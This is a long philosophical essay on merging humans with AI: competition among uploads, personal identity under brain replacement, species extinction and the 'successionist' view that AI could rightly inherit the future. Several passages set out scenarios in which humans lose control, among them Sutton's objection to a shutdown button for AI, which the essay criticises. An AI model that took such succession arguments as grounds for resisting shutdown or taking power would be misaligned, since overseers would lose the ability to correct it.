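In Moravec's story, each upload chooses to change, but values can also disappear from a population without any individual changing, because those who hold them multiply more slowly. Suppose that one type of mind makes up 1 per cent of a population and grows by 10 per cent a year, while all the others grow by 5 per cent. Each year the ratio of the first type to the rest rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 99 years. After about another 99 years, the faster-growing type makes up 99 per cent of the population.

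By the halfway point, the others have become about 125 times as numerous as they were at the start. But in a world where numbers or wealth bring power, they have gone from deciding nearly everything to deciding half of it, and they will soon decide very little.

Uploads could multiply much faster than people, which would leave less time to respond. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests that an upload population could double in days or less. If the growth rates in the example were weekly, the fast type would make up half the population in under two years instead of a century. Copying also passes on values more faithfully than parenting does, so the copies of a fast-multiplying type tend to multiply fast too.

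In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what this might do to an economy. He assumes that people learn to upload brains before anyone can write human-level AI, so every worker is either a biological human or an upload. In his story, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She may agree if she thinks the copy would earn enough to make its life worth living, and the copy can soon start work, without a childhood or law school. The copying can continue until the wage for contract lawyers has fallen to the lowest she would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of her. Even if most uploads refused such offers, a few who accepted would be enough to bring the wage down for everyone.

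As wages fall, the uploads who keep multiplying are capable people who will work for very little and value life even when it is hard. Hanson expects lenders to speed up this selection by seeking candidates with extreme and pliable values, who are most likely to repay the cost of their copies. He thinks the successful lineages would give up any comforts that did not add to their long-term productivity. They would rarely have children, since a trained adult copy is a better investment. Many would see the end of a copy as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

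Hanson is much less troubled by these heirs than Bostrom is. He points out that total wealth would rise, so people who refused to copy themselves could grow richer without working if they owned shares in the firms lending to uploads. This assumes that the law protects them and that they bought the shares in time, but most people's main asset is their ability to earn a wage. Even if both assumptions held, Hanson expects these people to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage", which sounds similar to the comfortable pets that Buterin wanted people to avoid becoming.

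### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examines what could happen if some uploads had no objection to dying for their group. He calls such a group a superorganism. Its members might be copies of someone who cares more about a cause or a family of copies than about any one copy's survival. Some people already think that way, and soldiers risk their lives for their countries.

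Their willingness would make them much more productive. A superorganism could save an upload when it was most alert, then run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterward, so that no worker was ever tired, bored or asleep. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The superorganism could also try thousands of teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best-trained one and delete the others. This would be much harder with uploads that minded being deleted. If competition had already pushed wages down to the cost of running an upload, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid the rest for computer hardware.

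The same attitude would help them in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Individuals who care about their own survival would find that prospect terrible. A superorganism could treat it as routine, because it deletes and replaces its members every day and could use the spoils to build hardware for new ones. Countries that banned such minds might have to lift the ban or fall under the control of countries that allowed them.

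Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that successful organisations and species share values closely on small scales but much less on large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved version loses much of this learning. He also thinks that uploads could get most of the gains through property, contracts and trade. For example, a copy could agree before its creation to a life that ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

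This is a good objection to the idea that superorganisms would grow until they ran the world, but it gives less reason to think present human values would survive. Hanson acknowledges that a market in which copies accept such contracts still favours uploads that don't mind signing them, though he expects this selection to be weaker than the selection needed to produce loyalty to a superorganism.

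Minds that join together might have an advantage too. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, suggest that linked brains might share memories directly, whereas separate experts have to spend time explaining things to one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy think those ready to coalesce might benefit considerably. The joined-mind case could arise this way, with every member joining freely because staying out had become too great a disadvantage. As with superorganisms, though, the advantage depends on how easily minds adapted to different work can combine.

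### Outsourcing the mind

In Bostrom's most extreme scenario, "mindless outsourcers," uploads buy services that replace their own thinking, though none of them wants to die or join a group. Researchers have learned to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload then has little reason to do its own arithmetic or find its own words when it can rent modules that do these things better. Eventually it hires an "executive" module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, are less efficient and lose out over time.

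If the modules feel nothing, the process could end in a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it. For Bostrom, the catastrophe would be that nobody was left to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. In a milder scenario, minds stay conscious but spend all their time on repetitive work, because friendship, jokes, music and play no longer help anyone compete.

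Nobody seizes power in either scenario, and there may be no AI with a plan. Humans would lose control of the future because nobody was controlling it. The argument about selection is therefore quite different from Yampolskiy's, in which the AI part of a hybrid ends up making the decisions.

Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will keep producing things we value, but he does not predict these outcomes. He also considers some grounds for hope. For example, human-sized minds might turn out to be the most efficient arrangement if modules work well only with others that fit them closely. That is possible, but it assumes that a design that evolved inside a skull will still be best when minds can exchange modules at will.

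Another hope is that play and art would survive as displays of quality. Only a healthy peacock can grow an impressive tail, so the tail is evidence of health, and some human accomplishments may work in the same way. This depends on future minds still needing difficult or risky displays to prove their quality. Bostrom doubts they would, because uploads that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give better evidence than a poem. Some of these displays also have little value in themselves, such as posturing that leads to gang violence.

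Bostrom describes two ways minds with human-like values could lose the competition. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely as a small minority with a falling share of the world's wealth, as the slower type does in the growth example. He doubts that they could hold on to their property forever against much more powerful rivals. Even if they could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported lives worth living. People who care mainly about themselves and their families may disagree, and for them the argument depends on how safe the minority would be.

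### Could a world order stop the competition?

Bostrom's own remedy is a singleton, his term for a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay conscious and keep their interests, so that their share of the population stopped shrinking. In the growth example, a tax that cut the fast type's growth from 10 per cent to 5 would hold it at 1 per cent of the population for as long as the tax lasted. With a weaker tax that left it growing at 6 per cent, the fast type would still reach half the population, but in about 485 years instead of about 99.

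A single country could not do this for long. If it taxed its most productive minds, it would grow more slowly than countries that didn't, and the same selection would take place between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

The remedy depends on a singleton forming early enough. If competition has already gone on for some time, the uploads who set up the singleton may not share the values it was supposed to protect. Shulman raises this problem and suggests selecting and testing the first uploads very carefully. He also thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build, since copies of one trusted mind could staff an entire police force, and a fresh copy could replace each officer before the officer's loyalties drifted. Such a police force could protect a liberal constitution, but it could also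 make a tyranny permanent.

It also matters who or what would be in charge. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a dictatorship and a benevolent superintelligent machine with overwhelming power. The machine would end the competition by giving an AI the control that merging was meant to preserve for humans. A democratic world government would avoid this, but it would need far more international agreement than supporters of merging think possible when they say that nobody can stop superhuman AI.

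### What a delay could be worth

Even if people would eventually lose control, delaying the loss might help them. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon holds that emulation is "not a stable resting point" but may help people build safe AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how, if uploading came first, a research team could upload itself and work on AI safety at high speed. At a thousand times the normal rate, the team would do more than eighty years of work in a month. If nobody else could run uploads yet, the team might not have to trade safety for speed.

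The plan works only if the team finishes before its lead runs out, and if its members still want to help everyone else after decades of subjective time spent mostly with one another. Such a group could have tremendous power, so Sotala and Yampolskiy say it would need to be extremely reliable and trustworthy. The rest of humanity, thinking a thousand times more slowly, would struggle to check whether it was.

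## The view that merging would end the person or the species

The arguments about competition rest on the assumption that a person survives merging. Some philosophers doubt this. Others are more concerned that merging would end the human species. People often treat these two claims as one, but either could be true without the other. If one woman died while uploading her brain, the species would continue. If everyone alive uploaded and survived, there would be no members of *Homo sapiens* left.

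In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a case that is useful for testing what different writers say about the individual. Each month, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man called Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that responds to every signal exactly as the lost tissue would have. After a hundred months, Dave has no biological brain left.

### Schneider's two worries

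In her book *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines a shop that sells brain enhancements. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with John Horgan for Scientific American, she describes one of them, a package called "Merge" that augments all of the customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. Schneider supposes that the procedure is medically safe, and asks whether the customer would still exist at the end.

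One of her worries is that microchips may not support consciousness. Nobody fully understands why the brain's information processing feels like anything, or whether the same processing in a chip would. If chips cannot support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain that do would diminish or end the customer's conscious life. She might still go to work and talk to her friends without experiencing anything. Schneider assumes only for the sake of argument that chips are the wrong material, and suspects that researchers can eventually find out whether they are.

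If chips are the wrong material for consciousness, merging also becomes much less useful. People would have to stop adding chips when their experience began to fail, whereas an AI with no consciousness to lose could keep improving. People might therefore not be able to both remain conscious and keep up with AI.

Schneider's other worry is that, even if chips could be conscious, the conscious mind at the end might be someone else. If a person depends on having a working brain, replacing too much of it will at some point kill her, which Schneider calls "brain drain". She takes the same view of uploading. In the television comedy *Upload*, a man called Nathan has his brain scanned after an accident and wakes up in a digital resort. Schneider thinks the real Nathan died on the scanning table and that what woke up was at best a double.

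If either worry is right, Dave is in danger, but nobody can tell him when the harm would come. He might lose some of his experience in the first month, if the surgeons start with the wrong tissue, or he might die in month 30 or month 80. Schneider therefore advises great care over adding even a single chip. She mostly objects to taking an enormous risk without a good reason. She still calls herself a transhumanist, and would gladly take slow, biological enhancements if she knew that she would still be herself. If she had a month to live because of a brain tumour, she might try some chips and hope for the best.

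### Could consciousness fade unnoticed?

Chalmers thinks chips probably can support consciousness. He grants that we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but points out that we have no idea how neurons could be either. He adds that nobody has found a difference between the two that would explain why only neurons can support consciousness. He then uses gradual replacement to argue for a stronger conclusion.

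Since each circuit does exactly what the old tissue did, Dave behaves just as he would have without the operations. If he used to say that he was conscious, he still says so. His experience must either vanish all at once, fade over many operations, or stay as it was.

Suppose Dave's experience vanishes all at once, in month 43. We can divide that month's operation into ten smaller ones and ask which of them ended his experience. If it dwindled over several of them, this is a case of fading. If a single one ended it, we can divide that one again. Eventually we must say either that Dave's experience faded or that a single neuron, or part of one, made the difference between a full conscious life and none. Chalmers finds the second answer extremely unlikely.

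Suppose instead that Dave's consciousness fades. By month 50, he might see only in black and white, or have no experience of sound. But he would still describe the colours of a sunset correctly and, as far as anyone can tell, believe that he sees them. He would be conscious and reason as well as ever, yet be completely wrong about what he was experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is implausible too, and concludes that Dave's consciousness most likely stays throughout.

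The argument works only if the replacements are perfect. If neurons do something that no computation can reproduce, engineers could not make Dave's circuits from computer hardware, and Chalmers acknowledges that he is assuming neurons do no such thing. People may also be worse judges of their own experience than the argument requires. Some patients who have gone blind through brain damage insist that they can see. This comparison helps Schneider only a little, because those patients bump into the furniture and the same damage may have affected their judgement, while nothing is wrong with Dave's.

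A harder problem is how anyone could check. One test Schneider proposes in her book is to replace a part of someone's brain that supports consciousness with a chip, then find out whether anything is missing from her experience. This might produce a useful answer if the chip were imperfect, but a chip that perfectly duplicated that part's function would make her say she felt fine whether or not she did. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who are partly silicon and behave normally, hardly anyone will doubt that they are conscious. He is probably right about what people will believe, but their belief would not be further evidence that these friends and relatives are conscious, since they would behave normally in either case.

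### Would it still be Dave?

Even if the mind at the end is conscious, it may not be Dave's. As Chalmers points out, a perfect twin of yours would have the same kinds of experience as you, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead. So we also need a view about what makes someone the same person over time. Biological theories require a brain or a living organism to survive intact, while psychological theories require a continuing chain of memories and other mental states, each causing later ones.

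Philosophers disagree about this. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. When asked about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter, 38 per cent said the traveller survives and 31 per cent said the traveller dies. The survey did not ask about uploading.

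Chalmers gives an argument on each side. In the first, technicians scan Dave's brain without harming it and run the copy. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends, because he *is* Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make him Dave. This supports Schneider's claim about Nathan.

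The other argument uses the monthly operations, each of which replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain. After one month, Dave is surely still Dave. If replacing 1 per cent of a brain never turns one person into another, he is the same man in month 2 as in month 1, and so on to month 100. Anyone who denies this must say that one of the operations killed him. If we divide that operation into smaller steps as before, they must also say that losing a single neuron can kill a person, so ordinary cell death might be killing us without our knowing. They could answer that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be gradually killing us too.

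I don't put much weight on the small steps alone. A heap of sand differs from a few scattered grains, though no single grain makes the difference. A biological theorist can likewise say that the man in month 100 has no brain, and so is not Dave, even though Dave didn't die in any particular month.

Chalmers has a better argument. If Dave is awake during every operation and his experience is never interrupted, a single stream of consciousness runs from the first month to the last, and it would be strange to say that it began as his and ended as someone else's. This argument depends on his consciousness not fading.

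Chalmers accepts that Dave would survive years of gradual replacement, then asks what would happen if the surgeons worked faster. It is hard to see why doing the same thing in hours or minutes should kill him. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. An opponent can answer that a person's survival depends on the stages in between. A ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time arguably remains the same ship, while an exact replica from a shipyard is a new one. Chalmers does not claim to know who is right. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before the destructive kind. For anyone who shares his doubts, whether uploading is gradual or destructive matters a great deal, even if the resulting software is identical.

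### Parfit on what matters

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), questioned whether we should care so much about remaining the same person. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two new bodies, and both resulting people remember his life and carry on with his plans. They are two people, so they cannot both be him. Yet if only one half had survived, we would probably say he had lived. It would be odd to call the outcome as bad as death merely because both halves survived.

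Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation that can hold even if the later person is not the same person. The relation consists of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity means overlapping chains of those links. Parfit did not discuss uploading, as Chalmers notes, but his view extends to it easily. If Dave's circuits only duplicate his brain, the man in month 100 has everything that matters, whether or not we call him Dave.

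Merging, however, is supposed to change people, since an exact copy of an ordinary mind would be no cleverer than the original. Suppose that each monthly operation also removes 1 per cent of Dave's remaining links to his original self. Each month Dave keeps 99 per cent of the previous month's links, so the chain never breaks. But his direct links to the original fall to half after 69 months and to about 37 per cent after 100. If each operation removed 5 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent would be left after 100 months. On Parfit's view, the original Dave would have some reason to care about this distant successor, but less than he has to care about himself next month.

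Chalmers is more relaxed about such changes. He thinks it reasonable to say that the original person survives even a complete overhaul if it happens one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Schneider would avoid radical shifts in her abilities over a short period. A slow pace would satisfy them both, but people who merge to keep up with AI may not be free to go slowly.

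### The end of the species

In a Salon article (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres defines terminal extinction as the permanent disappearance of our species, and final extinction as its disappearance without successors. If everyone uploaded and nobody had biological children any more, terminal extinction would occur without final extinction. Torres uses the term normative extinction for cases where our successors lack something they ought to have. If Schneider's worry about chips is correct, a world of unconscious uploads would be an example.

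These distinctions matter because some writers use "humanity" very broadly. Torres (2025) explains in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence could kill every one of us without causing human extinction, because it would be part of humanity. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one works towards an outcome the other fears. The philosophical paper *‘Humanity’* argues that what we take humanity to mean depends on what we value about humans.

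Torres accuses some advocates of merging with AI of accepting, or even wanting, terminal extinction. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* mainly criticises Altman's 2017 essay, which presented merging as probably our best hope. Torres considers uploading the full version of a merge. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he later signed up with the company Nectome to have it digitised when he dies. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) argues that uploads would be so unlike us that they would count as a new species, because they would have no bodies, would not age, and could share memories so easily that the boundaries between individuals might dissolve. On this view, the merge that Altman proposes as a way to avoid extinction would itself be a form of extinction.

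That follows if everyone uploads, but Altman has not said that everyone must, and his 2025 essay expects many people not to plug in. Torres replies that by Altman's own account, those who stay out will end up enslaved. This misreads Altman, whose remark that "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us" describes a future without any merge, not what happens to individuals who decline to join one. Torres argues more convincingly that billionaires are unlikely to share a digital paradise with everyone else, and that obsolete people are easy to dispose of. But this argument is about who would hold power, and it would apply even if the billionaires were still biologically human.

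The charge also applies to some forms of merger much more than others. A person with an implant still has a human body and can have human children. Torres objects to replacing the human condition but accepts technologies that improve people's lives as humans, and gives pacemakers and cochlear implants as examples of ways we have already joined ourselves to machines.

Torres's own ethics narrow the objection further. In the 2025 paper, Torres defends, with some qualifications, the view that extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering or cuts lives short. On this view, the end of the species would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. By the same reasoning, a merger that everyone freely chose and survived would be terminal extinction, but not bad. Torres therefore has to show that the merger would be forced on people, would leave many of them to a worse fate,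 or would kill them. Whether it would kill them depends on whether Schneider or Chalmers is right. If Nathan died on the scanning table, uploading everyone would be mass death, and people's consent would hardly make it less bad, because they would have agreed in the belief that they would survive.

### Agar and Bostrom on radical enhancement

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar does not object to moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise our abilities far beyond anything currently possible for humans. He argues that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. For example, a woman who cares most about bringing up her children and playing in an amateur orchestra might find both unbearably slow if her mind ran a thousand times faster. She might be perfectly happy with whatever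 replaced them, but by her original standards she would have lost what made her life worth living.

Agar also argues that uploading is a bad bet. He calls the argument Searle's wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who denies that running the right program is enough to produce a mind. Someone who uploads dies if Searle is right, and if he is wrong she gains something, though perhaps not much compared with the biological enhancements available by then. If, for example, she values a good biological life at 80, a successful upload at 100 and death at zero, she should upload only when she is more than 80 per cent confident that it will work.

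The wager depends on having a good life to lose. If Schneider's imagined patient values her last month at 1, a 2 per cent chance of a successful upload would be worth taking. Supporters of merging think we are all more like the patient than we realise, because AI will soon leave ordinary humans dead or powerless. Agar does not show that they are wrong, but he shows how bad the alternatives have to be before uploading makes sense.

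Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) predates Agar's book and responds to earlier critics of enhancement such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama. Bostrom separates the fear that becoming posthuman would be degrading in itself from the fear that posthumans would threaten everyone else. He answers the first fear by arguing that what we are depends on our technology and society as well as our genes. A hunter-gatherer might already see us as posthuman, yet we don't think we have lost our dignity. He adds that a trait isn't worth keeping just because it is natural, since cancer and dementia are natural too.

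This is a good answer to people who object to any change in human nature. It is less effective against Agar, who can agree that posthumans would have dignity and still deny that we have reason to become posthuman.

Bostrom responds to the second fear by pointing out that people with very different abilities already live together peacefully under the same laws. But the differences between people today are small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. We have no experience of sharing a legal system across a gap like that. In an essay on evolution the year before, Bostrom was much less hopeful that weaker minds could keep their property.

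### A Catholic objection

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a document by the Catholic Church's International Theological Commission, criticises transhumanism for treating human limits as defects and the body as raw material. Pope Leo XIV approved its publication. It teaches that the soul organises matter into a living body, so a person's body is part of who she is. In its view, someone who remodels her body at will comes to own a body instead of being one. The Commission sees this as a revival of Gnosticism, a set of ancient beliefs in which salvation meant escaping the body and the material world.

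The Commission welcomes the benefits of medical technology and does not ask people to be content with life as it is, since Christians hope for eternal life. But they expect to receive that life from God, in both body and soul, and the Commission says that humanity needs a "saving relationship" more than an evolutionary leap. It also argues that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life, and that disabled people's experience challenges the view that these traits are only faults to remove.

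This teaching seems to imply that Dave does not survive to month 100 as a whole human person, however many of his memories the machine stores. A biological theorist would say something similar. Someone who does not believe in souls has no reason to accept the Commission's argument for this conclusion, but its social argument requires no religious belief. The Commission warns that humanity could divide into an enhanced group and a "pre-technological humanity ultimately doomed for extinction". It is unclear whether wealth, culture or a willingness to experiment would determine who belongs to which group, and who would have the power to decide.

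### Survival and control

When supporters say that merging would let humans keep control, they might mean that the people who have power now would still have it, or only that power would stay with humanity in some broader sense. The upload case from the beginning shows the difference. If Schneider is right about uploading, every minister and chief executive who uploaded has died, and doubles are running the government and the firms under their names. Those people have then not kept control, even though no AI has seized it.

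If Chalmers is right and the ministers were uploaded by gradual replacement, the same people may have been in office all along. On Parfit's view, it depends on how much they have changed. After a hundred months of heavy modification, so few links to the original ministers might remain that it would be misleading to say they were still in charge. Whether *humanity* kept control depends instead on whether the word includes descendants of comparable moral status or only *Homo sapiens*.

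An outside observer might not be able to tell which of these had happened. The uploads would say they had survived, and would probably believe it. Courts and voters used to partly artificial friends and relatives would be inclined to agree, and would let the uploads keep their property and jobs. If the scan were harmless, BioDave could object if DigiDave tried to take over his firm, but a destructive scan would leave no original to contest the copy's claim.

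## The view that being succeeded is not a loss

Someone could accept that uploading kills people, and that a world of uploads would have no humans in it, without seeing that world as a defeat. Some writers and AI researchers think machines or posthumans could be humanity's heirs, much as children inherit from their parents without conquering them. Critics call this view successionism, where a successor is a being or population that takes humanity's place as the holder of power.

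Supporters of this view disagree about what makes something an heir. Possible requirements are that it originate with us, be conscious, or share our values, but at least one prominent supporter insists on none of these. An upload that easily counts as an heir on one account can fail to count on another.

### What the definition of existential risk leaves open

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*, so if machines replaced every human and then flourished, that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Intelligent life from Earth might still achieve more than humans could.

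But not every replacement is acceptable under the definition either. By 2013 Bostrom was writing about the potential for "desirable" development, so applying the definition requires deciding which futures are desirable. In one of his examples from 2002, which involves no AI, a single uploaded human mind improves itself so quickly that it takes over the world, stops anyone else from uploading, and arranges the future to suit itself. Bostrom counts this as an existential catastrophe, even though the successor has a human origin, because so little of what was possible and desirable would come about.

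Some people go further and think that bringing about posthuman futures should be a goal of work on existential risk, according to *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Children of our minds

The best-known image of this view, machines as humanity's children, comes from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected robots with human intelligence within about fifty years. People would benefit from the robots' work for a time, then fade away as elderly parents do, while the robots went out into the wider universe. He thought little need be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even how individual minds had worked.

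For Moravec, an heir has to come from us and resemble us. He later described the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". An upload meets both conditions, and may even be the original person rather than an heir. Moravec believed that a person is a pattern, not a particular body, so someone would survive having their brain copied and replaced, layer by layer, by a robot surgeon. He proposed uploading for people who would rather join the machines than be left behind. But a few years later he wrote that uploads would have to shed their human features to keep up with the machines, so they might end up much like them.

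### Descendants without DNA

Robin Hanson takes the family comparison literally. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he counts as your "genes" whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. He argues that for at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. People are now giving AIs tendencies towards friendship, laughter, law and inquiry, which those AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they help build. Hanson concludes that AIs are our descendants. Evolution made us fear powerful strangers who live alongside us, but it also favours indulging our descendants, even when they are very different from us. He therefore thinks people who fight AI are applying the wrong instinct.

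This idea of a descendant is so broad that, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson accepts a novel as one, and even a pebble that someone has set moving by kicking another pebble. He therefore ranks descendants, and the ones most worth indulging inherit more of our features, need our support most, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. An upload ranks extremely high on inheritance because it starts with everything its original remembers and cares about. A hybrid also ranks high for as long as its human part affects what it does. Hanson does not make consciousness or shared values separate requirements, though either could be among the inherited features.

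One reader replied that Hanson had not shown why anyone should *care* about descendants of this kind, which is a serious gap. People who don't want children are not making a mistake by having none, even though natural selection works against them. Adoption is a better example for Hanson because it shows that parents can love a child who has none of their DNA, but they love that child, not just anything that carries on their habits. Econlib (2016) had already complained that Hanson is taking a philosophical position, not a social scientific one, when he counts uploads as our descendants.

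### Succession as inevitable

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, argued that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

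The last step of Sutton's argument is less certain than he suggests, because the cleverest people do not usually run countries. But differences in intelligence between people are small, and humans have far more power than chimpanzees, so a large enough gap might well have the effect he expects. Even so, the argument shows only that succession will happen, and Sutton accepts that some versions of it would be bad.

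Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed beings. Plants and animals make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Designers understand what they make and can change it, and designed minds will be able to design further minds. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this. He says it is our choice whether to call the new minds our offspring, so he seems to require nothing in particular of an heir.

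Sutton includes augmented humans in his forecast but gives them no special place. An upload does not fit his history well, because technicians could scan and copy a brain without understanding it. The upload would then be one more replicator, though one that runs on a computer. It would belong to his fourth stage only once someone understood it well enough to redesign it.

### A worthy successor

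Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, asks for much more. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In *Joscha Bach*, Faggella says his podcast explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". He wants a successor to be conscious and to keep expanding what he calls potentia, roughly the range of powers by which living things survive and act, but it doesn't have to share present human values.

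This almost reverses Hanson's ranking. A new upload inherits more from us than any AI does, but it is no more valuable than the person it copies, so Faggella has no reason to prefer it. A heavily enhanced hybrid might be worthy, but its worth would come from what the enhancements added.

Faggella's standard should also make people slower to hand over power, since nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious, let alone whether it matters more than we do. And a worthy successor might still have no right to replace us. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro no longer believes that AI is the next stage in the evolution of life, but he still finds the arguments compelling because nothing in science implies that humans must always be superior to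 machines. That is true, but it doesn't establish the duty. People may have to give up a job to someone better at it, but they don't have to give up everything else they have.

### Parents who are still alive

Children usually inherit after their parents die, but AI could take power while we are all still here. Sutton replies that we should not expect to control our children. In a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off if it did the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified by the idea, but they would also stop a grown son from killing his sister, and nobody thinks this makes them bad parents. When the essay's author asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton began by saying he didn't think there was anything "sacred about human DNA". That might be a reason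 not to mind the end of the species, but it doesn't give living people a reason to accept their own deaths.

Patel put a similar point to Sutton. He said that Nazis were human, but we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. He argued that being related to our successors is therefore not enough to reassure us. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, by giving it sound values without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to give. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop us from giving our children a good education.

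Hanson expects AIs to take on roles designed for humans and to live under the same laws, and he does not defend killing the humans they succeed. Matthew Barnett has also imagined AIs gaining most power lawfully. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes too much for granted here. Laws protect humans today partly because humans can enforce them, and those laws might not hold if AIs had most of the hard power.

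Hanson also compares people who fear AI with people who want to stop anyone from leaving Earth in case the descendants of those who leave come to dominate. Before any space people exist, he says, we have no reason to take Earth's side. But he allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than others' descendants. Most parents are in that position with AI, because their children are biological and would be poorly suited to a world that software dominates. Uploading would change this for families who wanted it, which may be the best reason Hanson's argument gives for merging.

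In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tests the view by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, presumably conscious, and have hopes of their own. He bets that even Google's co-founder Larry Page, who once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life, would want us to fight. Alexander bases the case for fighting on rights to life, liberty and property, not on human superiority. He would be most willing to accept AI successors if they did not want to replace us by force.

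### Does drift make AI no worse?

Hanson's strongest argument is that we would lose control of the future's values even without AI. Human values have changed a great deal, and he thinks competition and new technology caused most of that change, rather than people reasoning their way to better values. Our distant biological descendants may therefore seem as strange to us as any machine.

In September 2025 Hanson used this against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training tells us little about what an AI will want once it is much more powerful, and that most of what it could want would lead it to kill us. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he replies that the same argument would count against human descendants, because selection will change them unpredictably too.

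A commenter, whom Hanson addressed as one of the book's authors, compared this to changing an engine's design. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but a good engineer's changes may not. Hanson asked why it should be easier to make well-informed changes to human descendants than to AIs. One possible answer is that human descendants start with brains and emotions like ours, so engineers have less to get right. The same is true of uploads, at least until they start rewriting themselves.

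AI might also change much faster. Hanson doubts that clock time matters compared with how much the creatures involved experience, but it matters to anyone who is still alive. If a human generation takes 25 years and digital minds go through as much change a thousand times faster, their generations last about nine days. A woman with forty years left to live would see 1,600 of them, equivalent to forty thousand years of ordinary drift. The digital minds might find nothing unusual in this, but she would have to live under the rule of beings as remote from her as we are from Ice Age hunters, which happens to no one under ordinary drift.

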